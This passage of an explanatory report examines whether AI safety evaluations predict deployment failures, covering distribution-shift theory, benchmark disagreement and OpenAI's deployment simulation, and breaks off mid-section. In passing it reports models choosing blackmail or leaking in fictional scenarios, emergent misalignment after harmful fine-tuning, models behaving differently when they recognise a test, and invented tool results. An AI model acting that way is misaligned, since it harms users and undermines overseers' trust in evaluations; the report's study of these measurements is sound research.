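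Users also decide how much to tell an agent, how long to let it run and which model to use. Akata (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied such choices on four scientific tasks in which a coding agent had to find and operate a published specialist model. The information given to the agent affected outcomes more than its time limit or the size of the underlying model. An evaluation with thorough instructions may therefore overstate how well the agent will do for a user who writes one vague sentence. About 54% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same configuration, so an evaluator needs several runs to separate a real difference from chance.

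The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. The reanalysis started from the benchmark and relaxed its assumptions one at a time.

| Setting | Correct diagnoses |
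|---|---|
| Doctors write one complete prompt | 95% |
| Patients write one prompt | 83% |
| Patients write over several turns | 64% |
| Real users talk to the model and decide for themselves | 34% |

The final figure was no better than the figure for participants without a language model. The sizes of the first two drops, 12 and 19 points, depend on the order in which the researchers relaxed the assumptions, but their total of 31 points does not.

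As with evaluation awareness, the classification depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the patient's illness, every drop in the table is a regression shift, since the same illness leads to a different result. If the input is the text the model receives, the falls to 83% and 64% can be covariate shift, because patients describe an illness differently from doctors. A benchmark built from patients' own conversations could measure those falls. It would still miss the last 30 points of the decline, because users gave the final answer in the trial. Measuring that loss requires studying what people do with the model's advice.

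## Do the linear results hold for neural networks and language models?

The formulas for ridge regression require fixed features, squared error, a ridge-like fit, a known training covariance and known true coefficients. Developers train a language model in two broad stages, and neither meets all five conditions. In next-token training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

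### Which conditions fail

| Condition | Next-token training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | Fails: training changes every layer | Fails for the same reason |
| Squared error | Fails: the loss is a form of logistic loss | Fails: the aim is a high score |
| Ridge-like fit | Holds loosely at best | Holds loosely at best |
| Known training covariance | The developer could estimate it | Hard to define: the model writes its own examples |
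| Known true coefficients | Fails | Fails |

The last layer of a language model is linear. It multiplies a list of features by learned weights to score each possible next token. But training creates both the features and the weights, while the theory treats the features as given. After training, the features stay fixed, so evaluation and deployment share them. The gap identity would apply to the frozen model if the correct output were linear in those features and testers measured squared error. There is little reason to expect either condition to hold when the output is a whole reply that a grader marks as safe or unsafe.

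The assumption of a ridge-like fit comes closest to holding. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights as a ridge penalty does, though they apply it throughout the network. Many reinforcement learning methods also penalise moving far from the starting model, much like the two-stage regression of Shabanzadeh and colleagues. But in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own replies, whose distribution changes as it learns, so the examples are not independent draws from one distribution.

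The lack of true coefficients, β, is the most serious problem. In the earlier ridge example, the same pair of covariance matrices gave an excess risk of 0.4 or 1.1 depending on β. For safe behaviour, nobody has a β to put into the formula, and graders often disagree about which output is correct.

A change in the mix of tasks can still reverse the ranking of two language models, but a developer can't use covariances to calculate when this will happen.

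### The covariance depends on the embedding

To measure the covariance of a set of prompts, researchers first have to turn each prompt into numbers. They usually use an embedding, which is a list of features that a neural network computes for a piece of text. The same set of prompts has a different covariance matrix under a different embedding.

For example, suppose evaluation prompts ask for harmful help bluntly and real users ask for it indirectly. An embedding that mostly reflects topic could give both sets of prompts nearly the same covariance matrix. If the tested model handles blunt and indirect requests differently, the evaluation misleads even though the measured shift is close to zero.

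The scale of the features also affects any measured distance between the two sets of prompts. Multiplying one feature by ten multiplies its variance by 100, so that feature may dominate the distance. The gap in excess risk doesn't change, because the same model now has a coefficient a tenth as large for that feature, and the error in that coefficient is also a tenth as large.

The natural choice is the tested model's own features, but outsiders often can't access them, and the features change with each new version of the model.

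LeJeune and colleagues used a network's own features to study object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a photograph. They tested detectors from six model families, all trained on the photo collection COCO, and measured the squared error of the box coordinates on COCO and on a second collection, VOC. Every detector did worse on VOC, and the detectors' errors on the two collections fell roughly on a straight line when plotted against each other.

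They then examined the 512 features in the second-to-last layer of one detector, YOLOv5. The 100 strongest principal directions accounted for about 96% of the variance in each collection. The two sets of directions had a similarity of 0.855, where 1 means they span the same space. Squaring this gives 0.73, so on average about 73% of the squared length of a direction in one space lies inside the other, compared with about 20% for two random sets of 100 directions.

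This overlap fits their theory, in which a straight line follows if one space contains the other. But the support is limited, because the theory assumes one fixed set of features, while each of the six families has its own. An overlap in YOLOv5's features doesn't explain why a different detector falls on the same line.

Their second experiment shows what happens when features differ. They trained several networks to tell even from odd digits in MNIST and, at intervals during training, tested them on ARDIS, a harder set of handwritten digits. They fitted the theoretical curve for misclassification separately to each network by adjusting two numbers that describe the shift. These numbers differed between networks, even though the two sets of images were the same. The curve fitted well except for ResNet50, whose accuracy on ARDIS dipped when its accuracy on MNIST reached about 90%. LeJeune and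 colleagues believe this happened because the features were changing during training. During the dip, anyone relying on MNIST accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the network was improving on ARDIS too.

### Learning a regression from the prompt

The exact formulas apply most closely to language models in the case of in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth et al., 2025) studies this for linear regression tasks.

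Each prompt has its own coefficient vector w. The prompt contains several inputs, their outputs generated from w plus noise, and one more input whose output the model has to predict. The coefficient vectors vary between prompts with covariance matrix C_train in pretraining and C_test in testing. These task covariances describe how the right answers vary between tasks, whereas Σ_T and Σ_D describe the inputs. Here the inputs have the same distribution in pretraining and testing.

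This is not quite a covariate shift, even if the whole prompt counts as the input, because a few noisy examples leave w uncertain and the best guess then depends on which tasks are common.

The model is linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different parts of a prompt. After further simplification, it mainly averages the products of inputs and outputs in the examples to get a rough estimate of w, then corrects that estimate with a matrix learned in pretraining. Letey and colleagues fit this matrix by ridge regression, with a penalty that approaches zero. Each pretraining prompt is one data point, so the model meets the conditions for an exact formula. With d features per input, the matrix has about d² entries, and the number of pretraining prompts must grow in proportion to d².

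The formula gives the test error as the sum of two parts:

test error = scalar part + tr̄[C_test K],

where K is a matrix that depends on C_train, the noise, the length of the prompts and the amount of pretraining. The scalar part depends on C_test only through its average variance. The second part is the alignment measure. K has the same principal directions as C_train, but its values run in the opposite order, so test tasks add the most error where pretraining tasks varied least. (Letey and colleagues prove this ordering when there are more than d² pretraining prompts and conjecture it otherwise.)

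A shorter paper, *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Model for In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*, by Letey, Lu and Pehlevan, writes out every term. The expression becomes simple with unlimited pretraining prompts and unlimited distinct tasks. Let s_i and r_i now be the variances of the pretraining and test tasks along the i-th direction, σ² the noise variance, and α the number of examples in the prompt per feature. The excess risk is then

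average of ν²r_i/(s_i + ν)² + ((σ² + average r_i)/α) × average of s_i²/(s_i + ν)²,

with ν = (σ² + average s_i)/α. The first term has the same form as the shrinkage error of ridge regression, with ν in place of the effective penalty μ. Short prompts make ν large, so the model relies more on what was typical in pretraining.

Suppose, for example, that pretraining tasks have variance 1.8 in half of the directions and 0.2 in the other half. The prompts contain two examples per feature and no noise, so ν is 0.5.

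| Test tasks | Variance in strong directions | Variance in weak directions | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as pretraining | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Reversed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| Only strong directions | 2.0 | 0 | 0.22 |

Letey and colleagues find that, for a given total variance, the error is lowest when all test tasks lie along the single direction that varied most in pretraining, rather than when the test distribution matches the pretraining one.

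Letey and colleagues also asked which pretraining tasks are best when the test tasks are fixed. With unlimited pretraining, matching the test tasks must be best, because the model then minimises the test error itself. With few distinct pretraining tasks, they found that it could be better to concentrate the tasks more on the leading directions than the test does, because the model then learns a few important directions well instead of many poorly. This advantage fades as the number of distinct tasks grows, and too much concentration makes performance worse. So a pretraining mix that differs from deployment is not in itself evidence of worse performance.

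Adding distinct pretraining tasks could also raise the error when the test emphasised directions that had varied little in pretraining.

Letey and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with the usual nonlinear attention on the same kind of prompts, with 20 features per input. They kept the pretraining tasks fixed, varied the test tasks, and checked how well several measures ranked the resulting errors. The rank correlation was 0.99 for the alignment measure, 0.98 for a simplified version of it, and 0.96 for the average of r_i/s_i, which also determines the error of ordinary least squares under covariate shift. It was only 0.39 for centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity.

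This is good evidence that the linear theory can rank test distributions for a nonlinear network. But the simple average did nearly as well as the full measure, so we learn little about whether the more elaborate terms matter in practice. The network was also tiny and trained only on regression problems, and its task covariance was known, which isn't the case for a language model's pretraining text.

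### Accuracy on two test sets

Other researchers have compared many models on two test sets instead of using formulas. In the best-known early study, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out images like those in its training set against its accuracy on shifted images. With both axes stretched to spread out accuracies near 0% and 100%, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.

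| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs to a new collection made the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs to a new collection made the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to images from later years | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise that has the covariance of the images | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise that is equal in all directions | 0.44 |

Models usually did worse on the shifted images, so the lines were not the diagonal. Level errors were therefore common, but order errors were rare except between models with nearly equal accuracy.

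The last two rows directly test the role of covariance. Miller and colleagues proved that, in a simple setting with two classes of normally distributed inputs, linear classifiers fall close to a line if the shift only rescales the covariance. Noise equal in all directions changes the shape of the covariance matrix, while matched noise only scales it up. The fit was better with matched noise, as the theory predicted, even though most of the models were not linear.

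Their theory also requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the models, so the relation can break if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. Testers do something similar when they build a safety suite from prompts on which earlier models failed. The near-perfect linear fits for new photo collections may therefore not hold for such suites.

Some real datasets were also exceptions. On tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (guessing) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. On wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. For CIFAR-10, models that had never trained on its images also deviated from the main line. Language models resemble these exceptions more than the cases that fit the pattern, because each developer pretrains on its own collection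 of text.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions that reverse the slope. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, and added random errors to the labels. Among networks that fitted all the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on training-like images had lower accuracy on shifted images. The slope was positive when the labels were clean or the networks did not fit the training labels perfectly. Memorising wrong labels makes a model depend on irrelevant features, and a shift in those features causes mistakes. In a linear simulation with wrong labels, more training data raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the shifted one.

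Sanyal and colleagues also list exceptions reported in earlier work, including a curved relation when the shift changes the proportions of subgroups in the data. A change in the mix of tasks is a shift of this kind.

### The same comparison for language models

For next-token loss, the pattern holds well. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of language models on several collections of text and standard question sets. Loss on one collection predicted loss on another along a smooth curve, a power law with an offset. Changing the pretraining data moved models to a different curve, but changing their size, optimiser settings or even basic architecture had little effect on the curve.

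This agrees with the theorem on monotonic risks, which also assumes one training distribution. It suggests that a developer can compare two models trained on the same data with some confidence, but that models from rival companies may lie on different curves. However, these results are for loss before any reinforcement learning. In the question sets, the loss covers only the correct answer, so it doesn't measure how the model behaves when it writes freely.

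In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) compared shifted test sets with each other, which is closer to the evaluator's problem. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At each point in training, they measured accuracy on one familiar test set and seven shifted ones, and calculated how far accuracy on each shifted set was above or below what accuracy on the familiar set would predict. They then checked whether a model that beat the prediction on one shifted set also beat it on another.

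Boglioni and colleagues found that the correlation between the same two shifted sets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and that it did not grow stronger with model size. One 30-billion-parameter OPT model had 86.0% accuracy on one shifted set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. If this holds more widely, a good result on a shifted test suite helps little in predicting deployment performance once accuracy on ordinary data is known. The study covered only one task, with at most 128 training examples and models that are now old, so the result may not hold for current systems.

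Results for agents also depend heavily on the test conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) split the variation in agents' benchmark results into its sources. Lasting differences between models accounted for less of the variation than the combined effects of the benchmark, the task and the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Some models were better at some tasks than others, so an overall ranking was a poor guide to the best model for a given task.

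### Does any of this apply to safety?

The strong trends above are for accuracy and loss. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary benchmark scores correlated with human ratings in most areas, though apparently not in safety, but it compared only four models.

Safety evaluations have an extra difficulty because the scoring rule partly defines the correct output. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured the scoring rule's effect with five benchmarks of harmful requests and 13 open models. They generated each reply once and graded it with all five scoring methods. On one set of prompts, the benchmark's own method marked 97% of replies as unsafe, while another marked about 12%. In regression theory, changing the grader is a regression shift, so comparing the prompts more carefully can't correct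 for it.

For 8 of the 13 models, changing the scoring method moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive.

The benchmarks' rankings of models were more similar for some kinds of harm than for others. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud but 0.29 for privacy. Graders can probably agree more easily on what counts as help with fraud than on when an explanation of surveillance becomes harmful.

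The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle moved. One model fine-tuned for finance shifted by nine places out of 13. The least safe group included models deliberately modified to remove refusals, which almost any benchmark will rank near the bottom, whereas a developer usually chooses between much more similar models. The same caution applies to the image results, because a wide spread of accuracies can produce a high R² even if two models with similar accuracies change order.

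Benchmarks for agents agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four of them and found no evidence of a shared ranking. Agreement was 0.10 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. If there are no ties, this corresponds to an average rank correlation of about −0.2.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found little agreement in a larger comparison, in which three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models. This is unsurprising, since one benchmark tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in a record, another whether it resists instructions hidden in its data, and the third, AgentHarm, whether it carries out harmful tasks. AgentHarm did agree with a separate test of harmful requests, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97) after allowing for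 differences in the models' knowledge. This is some evidence that safety rankings carry over when both tests measure the same behaviour.

A trend across a few models can disappear when more are added, as Wang and colleagues found. Two of their benchmarks seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. OpenAI fitted its line for violent wrongdoing to only three models.

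The form of the question can also change a safety score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models, with over 60,000 scored replies. Removing the multiple-choice options changed the score by about 5 to 20 percentage points on four of five sets of questions. Scores rose on the bias and truthfulness questions and on questions that tempt the model to flatter the user, but fell on a test of general knowledge. Part of the change may come from grading, because an AI judge scored the open answers and a simple program scored the rest.

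Gringras also tried different scaffolds. Two changed the average safety score by less than a point. A third, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. The effect varied widely between models. On the questions about flattery, this scaffold lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 points. An evaluation of the bare models could therefore rank them wrongly for a product that uses this scaffold, even if users ask the same questions as the evaluation.

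All of these studies compare one test with another, so they don't measure how well a safety score predicts failures in real use. They do give a reason not to assume that the optimistic results for accuracy also hold for safety. In Wang and colleagues' data, models that scored higher on tests of knowledge also completed more customer-service tasks (rank correlation 0.60). But the more knowledgeable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (correlation between knowledge and safe choices −0.44).

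## Does the measured distance between test prompts and real prompts predict the error?

A developer can measure the distance between test prompts and real prompts before grading any replies. If that distance predicted the gap between evaluation error and deployment error, it would provide a warning with little work. The linear theory gives a reason to doubt that it does, because the gap depends on whether the prompts differ in directions where the model is wrong. Measured distances have predicted errors in some settings but not in others.

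### Safety benchmarks and ordinary chats

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. Kaur represented the prompts numerically using both TF-IDF, which counts a prompt's words and gives rare words more weight, and a sentence embedding from a small neural network.

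Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to real chats. With TF-IDF, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real chats. With the embedding, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

Part of this ratio may only reflect how narrow the benchmarks are. Chats cover everything from recipes to homework, so two random chats probably have little in common. If their average similarity were also about 0.05, benchmark prompts would be as similar to chats, on average, as chats are to each other. Also, if these figures are average cosine similarities, the usual choice, they depend only on the average vector of each set of prompts and contain no information about the covariance matrices in the ridge formulas.

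Kaur also used two measures of the distance between whole sets of prompts. On these measures, AdvBench and HarmBench are 0.014 to 0.022 apart, and the benchmarks are 0.014 to 0.020 from the chats. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region of adversarial prompts. But the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from ordinary chats, so these measures can hardly distinguish a different style of attack from an ordinary chat.

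Ordinary chats are also the wrong comparison for many safety claims, because real deployment includes deliberate attacks. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attack traffic. Kaur believes none exists and considers building one more urgent than building bigger benchmarks. Kaur did not compare the distances with failure rates, so the results show that the prompts differ but not whether that difference affects how often models fail.

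### Natural shifts in user prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, did measure performance. Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of real prompts from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. They grouped the English prompts by month, by type of user (how early people joined and how much they used the service) and by location. This gave 192 pairs of groups, with training prompts from one group and test prompts from the other.

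For each pair, they fine-tuned one model on the first group's prompts and a rival on prompts from the same group as the test prompts, repeating this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o then judged which model gave the better reply to each of 100 test prompts. Their main measure of similarity was MAUVE, which compares two sets of texts in an embedding space and is near 1 when the sets match. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96.

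| Kind of shift | Similarity (MAUVE) | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Within one kind of shift, performance tended to be worse when the prompts were further apart. As the delay between training and test prompts grew, similarity fell and the shifted model lost more often. Tokyo and California had unusually similar prompts for two locations (a similarity of 0.54), and the shifted model lost 77% of the time instead of the usual 88%. Seegmiller and Preum describe these patterns as correlations but don't give a coefficient.

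Distance predicted the loss rate poorly across different kinds of shift. Changing the type of user shifted the prompts least on all four distance measures, yet the loss rate was about twice as high as for shifts over time. The study's design may explain some of this gap. In the time comparisons, the rival model trained on every month up to the test month, so its data had much in common with the shifted model's. In the other comparisons, the rival trained only on the test group, which gave it a bigger advantage.

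Seegmiller and Preum summarise the results as a 73% average loss, which is the share of comparisons lost, not the drop in quality. A model that was slightly worse in every comparison would lose 100%. The similarity scores have a random baseline but the loss rates do not, so it is unclear how often a model would lose to one trained on another random sample of the same prompts.

LENS also compares two models on one set of prompts, while an evaluator needs to know how one model's error changes between two sets. The results are good evidence that it helps to train on prompts like those in deployment, but much weaker evidence about whether a test on the wrong prompts would have given the wrong failure rate.

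### Mixed results in other settings

Two studies of detectors that distinguish AI text from human text reached opposite results. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), a detector trained on one language model's text worked better on another's when the two models' texts were hard to tell apart (correlation 0.755). In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), detectors tended to lose less performance on more distant models, by all three standard measures of distance between embeddings. One possible reason is that telling two models' texts apart is close to the detector's own task, whereas a general embedding may mostly capture features the detector doesn't use.

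*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods of predicting a model's performance under distribution shift, using 29 datasets. Some use the distance between distributions, and others use the model's confidence or the agreement between several models. The methods worked on synthetic corruptions, which most earlier papers had used to test them. They did not work on diverse natural shifts, and a change in what users ask is a natural shift.

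The result most directly related to safety comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Before fine-tuning, Li, Dai and colleagues recorded the model's activations (its internal feature values) on 822 chat prompts and measured how far each prompt was from the centre of the harmful training data. After fine-tuning, an AI judge scored how harmful the model's replies were.

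Prompts closer to the harmful data drew more harmful replies, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single reply, because it uses scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and comes from the best layer of each network. The pattern is still strong, and it was almost absent before fine-tuning (−0.07).

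Here the dangerous prompts were the ones near the training data, though people usually worry about prompts far from it. This fits the theory, because the harmful training had caused the model's errors near its own data. Whether error rises or falls with distance therefore depends on where the model is wrong.

Distance stopped predicting harmfulness when Li and colleagues reworded eight questions or added random tokens to the end. These small changes altered the harmfulness of the replies considerably, but its correlation with distance was only between −0.23 and 0.07. They then used ridge regression to find the direction in activation space that best predicted harmfulness on the 822 chat prompts. A reworded question's position along this direction correlated with the harmfulness of the replies at 0.33 to 0.75 across the three models. The direction contains information that distance does not,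 but finding the direction required hundreds of graded replies from the fine-tuned model.

The choice of embedding also matters. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how the models' behaviour changed on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They then tried to predict these side effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between text embeddings of the values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the side effects, while the best methods based on the model's own activations reached 0.45.

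### The accuracy gap between two tasks

Some developers measure the distance between results instead of between prompts. For example, suppose an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct. If the scores are overconfident, the developer can fit a curve that corrects them on one task and reuse it on another. The accuracy gap is the difference between the two tasks in the share of correct answers. A large gap may seem like a sign that the curve won't transfer.

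Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this on 1,176 transfers of a curve from one task to another, using 13 judges and eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarisation. In the main set of 448 transfers, the gap between the two tasks had a correlation of 0.25 with how much the curve worsened the squared error of the scores (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). The correlation was only 0.09 when a different language model wrote the answers. Estimating the gap from the same answers used to measure the error would have raised the apparent correlation to 0.44.

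Afrin and Shihab also prove that the same accuracy gap can occur whether a judge's scores are accurate or badly wrong. Suppose a judge scores half of the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On the first and second tasks, these scores exactly match how often the answers are correct. On the third, answers scored 0.25 are correct 75% of the time, and answers scored 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. On every task, half of the answers are correct, so the accuracy gap between the first task and either of the others is zero, but the scores have no error on the second task and are off by 0.5 on the third. This is a constructed example, not something Afrin and Shihab observed in the data.

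A second proof applies to any method that uses only ungraded data from the new task. If an answer could be correct with probability 0.25 or 0.75 and nothing in the input shows which, the method's score must be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. Such cases involve regression shift, which measuring the distance between inputs cannot rule out.

The distance between the judge's scores on the two tasks didn't predict the error of the corrected scores either. The judge's raw error on 16 graded answers from the new task did predict it, with both sets of answers. Those 16 answers were even more useful for fitting a new curve. With a one-parameter correction, the new curve made the scores worse in 9% of transfers, compared with 13% for a curve from another task. With a two-parameter correction, the figures were 12% and 34%. Each task had only 40 questions, so the results of single transfers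 are noisy, but grading a few answers from the new task was clearly more useful than measuring the distance.

### Adding the model's sensitivity

Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine distance with information about the model. They consider a developer who replaces a model with one trained on shifted data and wants to know how much the error on the original data will change. The size of this change is at most the sum of four parts:

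- the old model's gap between training error and true error on its own distribution
- the same gap for the new model
- the difference between the two models' training errors
- a covariate shift penalty, which is how much the new model's error differs between the two distributions.

They estimate the first two parts on held-out data. They split the third into the effect of the different inputs and the effect of changing models, and bound the latter by how much the two models' outputs differ on the new inputs. The shift penalty is at most the model's sensitivity times the Wasserstein distance. Sensitivity is the fastest rate at which the model's loss can change with the input, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance that inputs from one set would have to move to turn it into the other.

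The calculation requires both models, labelled samples from both distributions, a way to turn inputs into features, and access to gradients. The true sensitivity is too hard to compute, so Anjidani and colleagues substitute the 99th percentile of the gradients on held-out examples. If this percentile is lower than the true sensitivity, the result is not a guaranteed bound.

The fourth part is the relevant one for an evaluator because it compares a single model on two distributions. But like other upper bounds, it can't show whether an evaluation understates or overstates deployment error. It also assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the input. A grader's verdict on a language model may not, since changing one word of a prompt can turn a refusal into compliance.

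In one image experiment, a method of choosing training examples cut the distance between the distributions from 0.177 to 0.098, while the change in error grew from 3.35 to 4.48. Judged by distance alone, the update would have seemed safer. In another, TRACE's ranking of 20 candidate updates had a correlation of 0.94 with the harm they did. All 20 had trained on the same kind of sketches, so the distance hardly varied, and the ranking probably depended mostly on how much each model's outputs had changed. Neither experiment involved language models.

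Their ridge regression example also shows why the direction of the shift matters. The original inputs have variance 1 in every direction, and the shift moves them all by the same vector. The developer fits the old model to the original inputs and the new one to the moved inputs, both with unlimited data and no intercept. With λ = 1 and true coefficients β of length 1, the old model's excess risk on the original inputs is 0.25. The table gives the results for two shifts, each with a Wasserstein distance of 0.5.

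| Direction in which the inputs move | Old model on moved inputs | New model on original inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Along β | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Perpendicular to β | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first shift raises the old model's error by a quarter, and the second has no effect. The first shift also makes the new model better on the original inputs. Anjidani and colleagues conclude that, for small shifts, both the change in error and their bound are proportional to the size of the shift. But their formula for the coefficients implies that the change in error is proportional to the square of the shift's size, so halving a small shift cuts the change to about a quarter but only halves the bound.

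### What would a better predictor measure?

A distance can sometimes show that the failure rates in testing and deployment are close. If the model responds to each prompt the same way in both settings, the rates can't differ by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. But this limit is too loose to help much with rare failures. If the failure rate on the test prompts is 20 in 100,000, a total variation distance of 0.01 would allow a deployment rate of 1,020 in 100,000, about 50 times as high.

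The gap is a single number, so a single number could in principle predict it, but only one that depends on the model as well as the prompts, as in the gap identity for linear models.

A developer could record a language model's activations on the test prompts and fit a ridge regression that predicts from them which replies fail. The predicted gap would be the regression's average prediction on real prompts minus its average on test prompts. Li and colleagues did something close to this with their fitted direction, but they used it to rank versions of the same question, not to compare a test suite with deployment.

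Such a predictor would still miss failures in directions that the test prompts don't cover. For example, if every test prompt looks like a test, it would miss changes in behaviour that come from the model recognising a test.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a covariance-alignment measure on safety evaluations. In the closest experiment, Letey and colleagues used their measure to rank a small transformer's errors almost perfectly, but on regression problems with known covariances.

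A proper test would predict the gap in failure rates for many pairs of models and prompt sets, then check the predictions against graded replies. The measure should predict the gap better than both an ordinary distance and simply grading a small sample of real conversations. For common failures, the results with AI judges suggest that a small graded sample will be hard to beat. A predictor based on activations would be more valuable for failures so rare that a small sample contains none, but the regression must also be fitted to examples of failure.

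## How accurate have forecasts of deployment behaviour been?

A developer can try to shrink the gap between test prompts and real prompts, rather than predict it, by testing the new model on real conversations. The failure rate on this test is a forecast of the failure rate in use, and the developer can check that forecast after release. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with deployment simulation, and their comparison of forecast and observed failure rates appears to be the most detailed one made public.

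### How deployment simulation works

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cuts the conversation off after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated grader checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that show a given kind is the forecast for it. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies.

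An opening may include earlier replies by the old model, so the new model often continues a conversation it would have handled differently. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply per conversation because, in early experiments, simulating more did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers left out business accounts, the Codex coding tool and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat better than office work.

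The forecasts covered 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies. A forecast can therefore match the observed rate even if GPT-5 misjudges what counts as harassment, as long as it makes the same mistakes before and after release.

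Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before anyone had seen the outcomes. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were therefore blind but not strictly pre-release. OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the forecasts pre-registered and does not mention the revision.

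### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

To forecast whether a behaviour will become more common, Williams and colleagues compared the simulated rates for the new and old models. Any bias that affects both simulations equally then cancels out. For example, the simulated harassment rate rose from 27.5 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 38.6 for GPT-5.1, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The forecast was right about the direction of change, but the simulated rate for GPT-5.1 was only about half the real one.

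OpenAI's challenging prompts cover nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

| Size of the real change | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

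The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 larger changes, and simulation was right each time. Three of the five were changes in extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the challenging prompts. Williams and colleagues count these as wrong forecasts, which is fair because a suite that no model fails can't predict a change. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 changes were for GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts. Simulation got all four right, and the challenging prompts got two right.

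### How close were the forecast rates?

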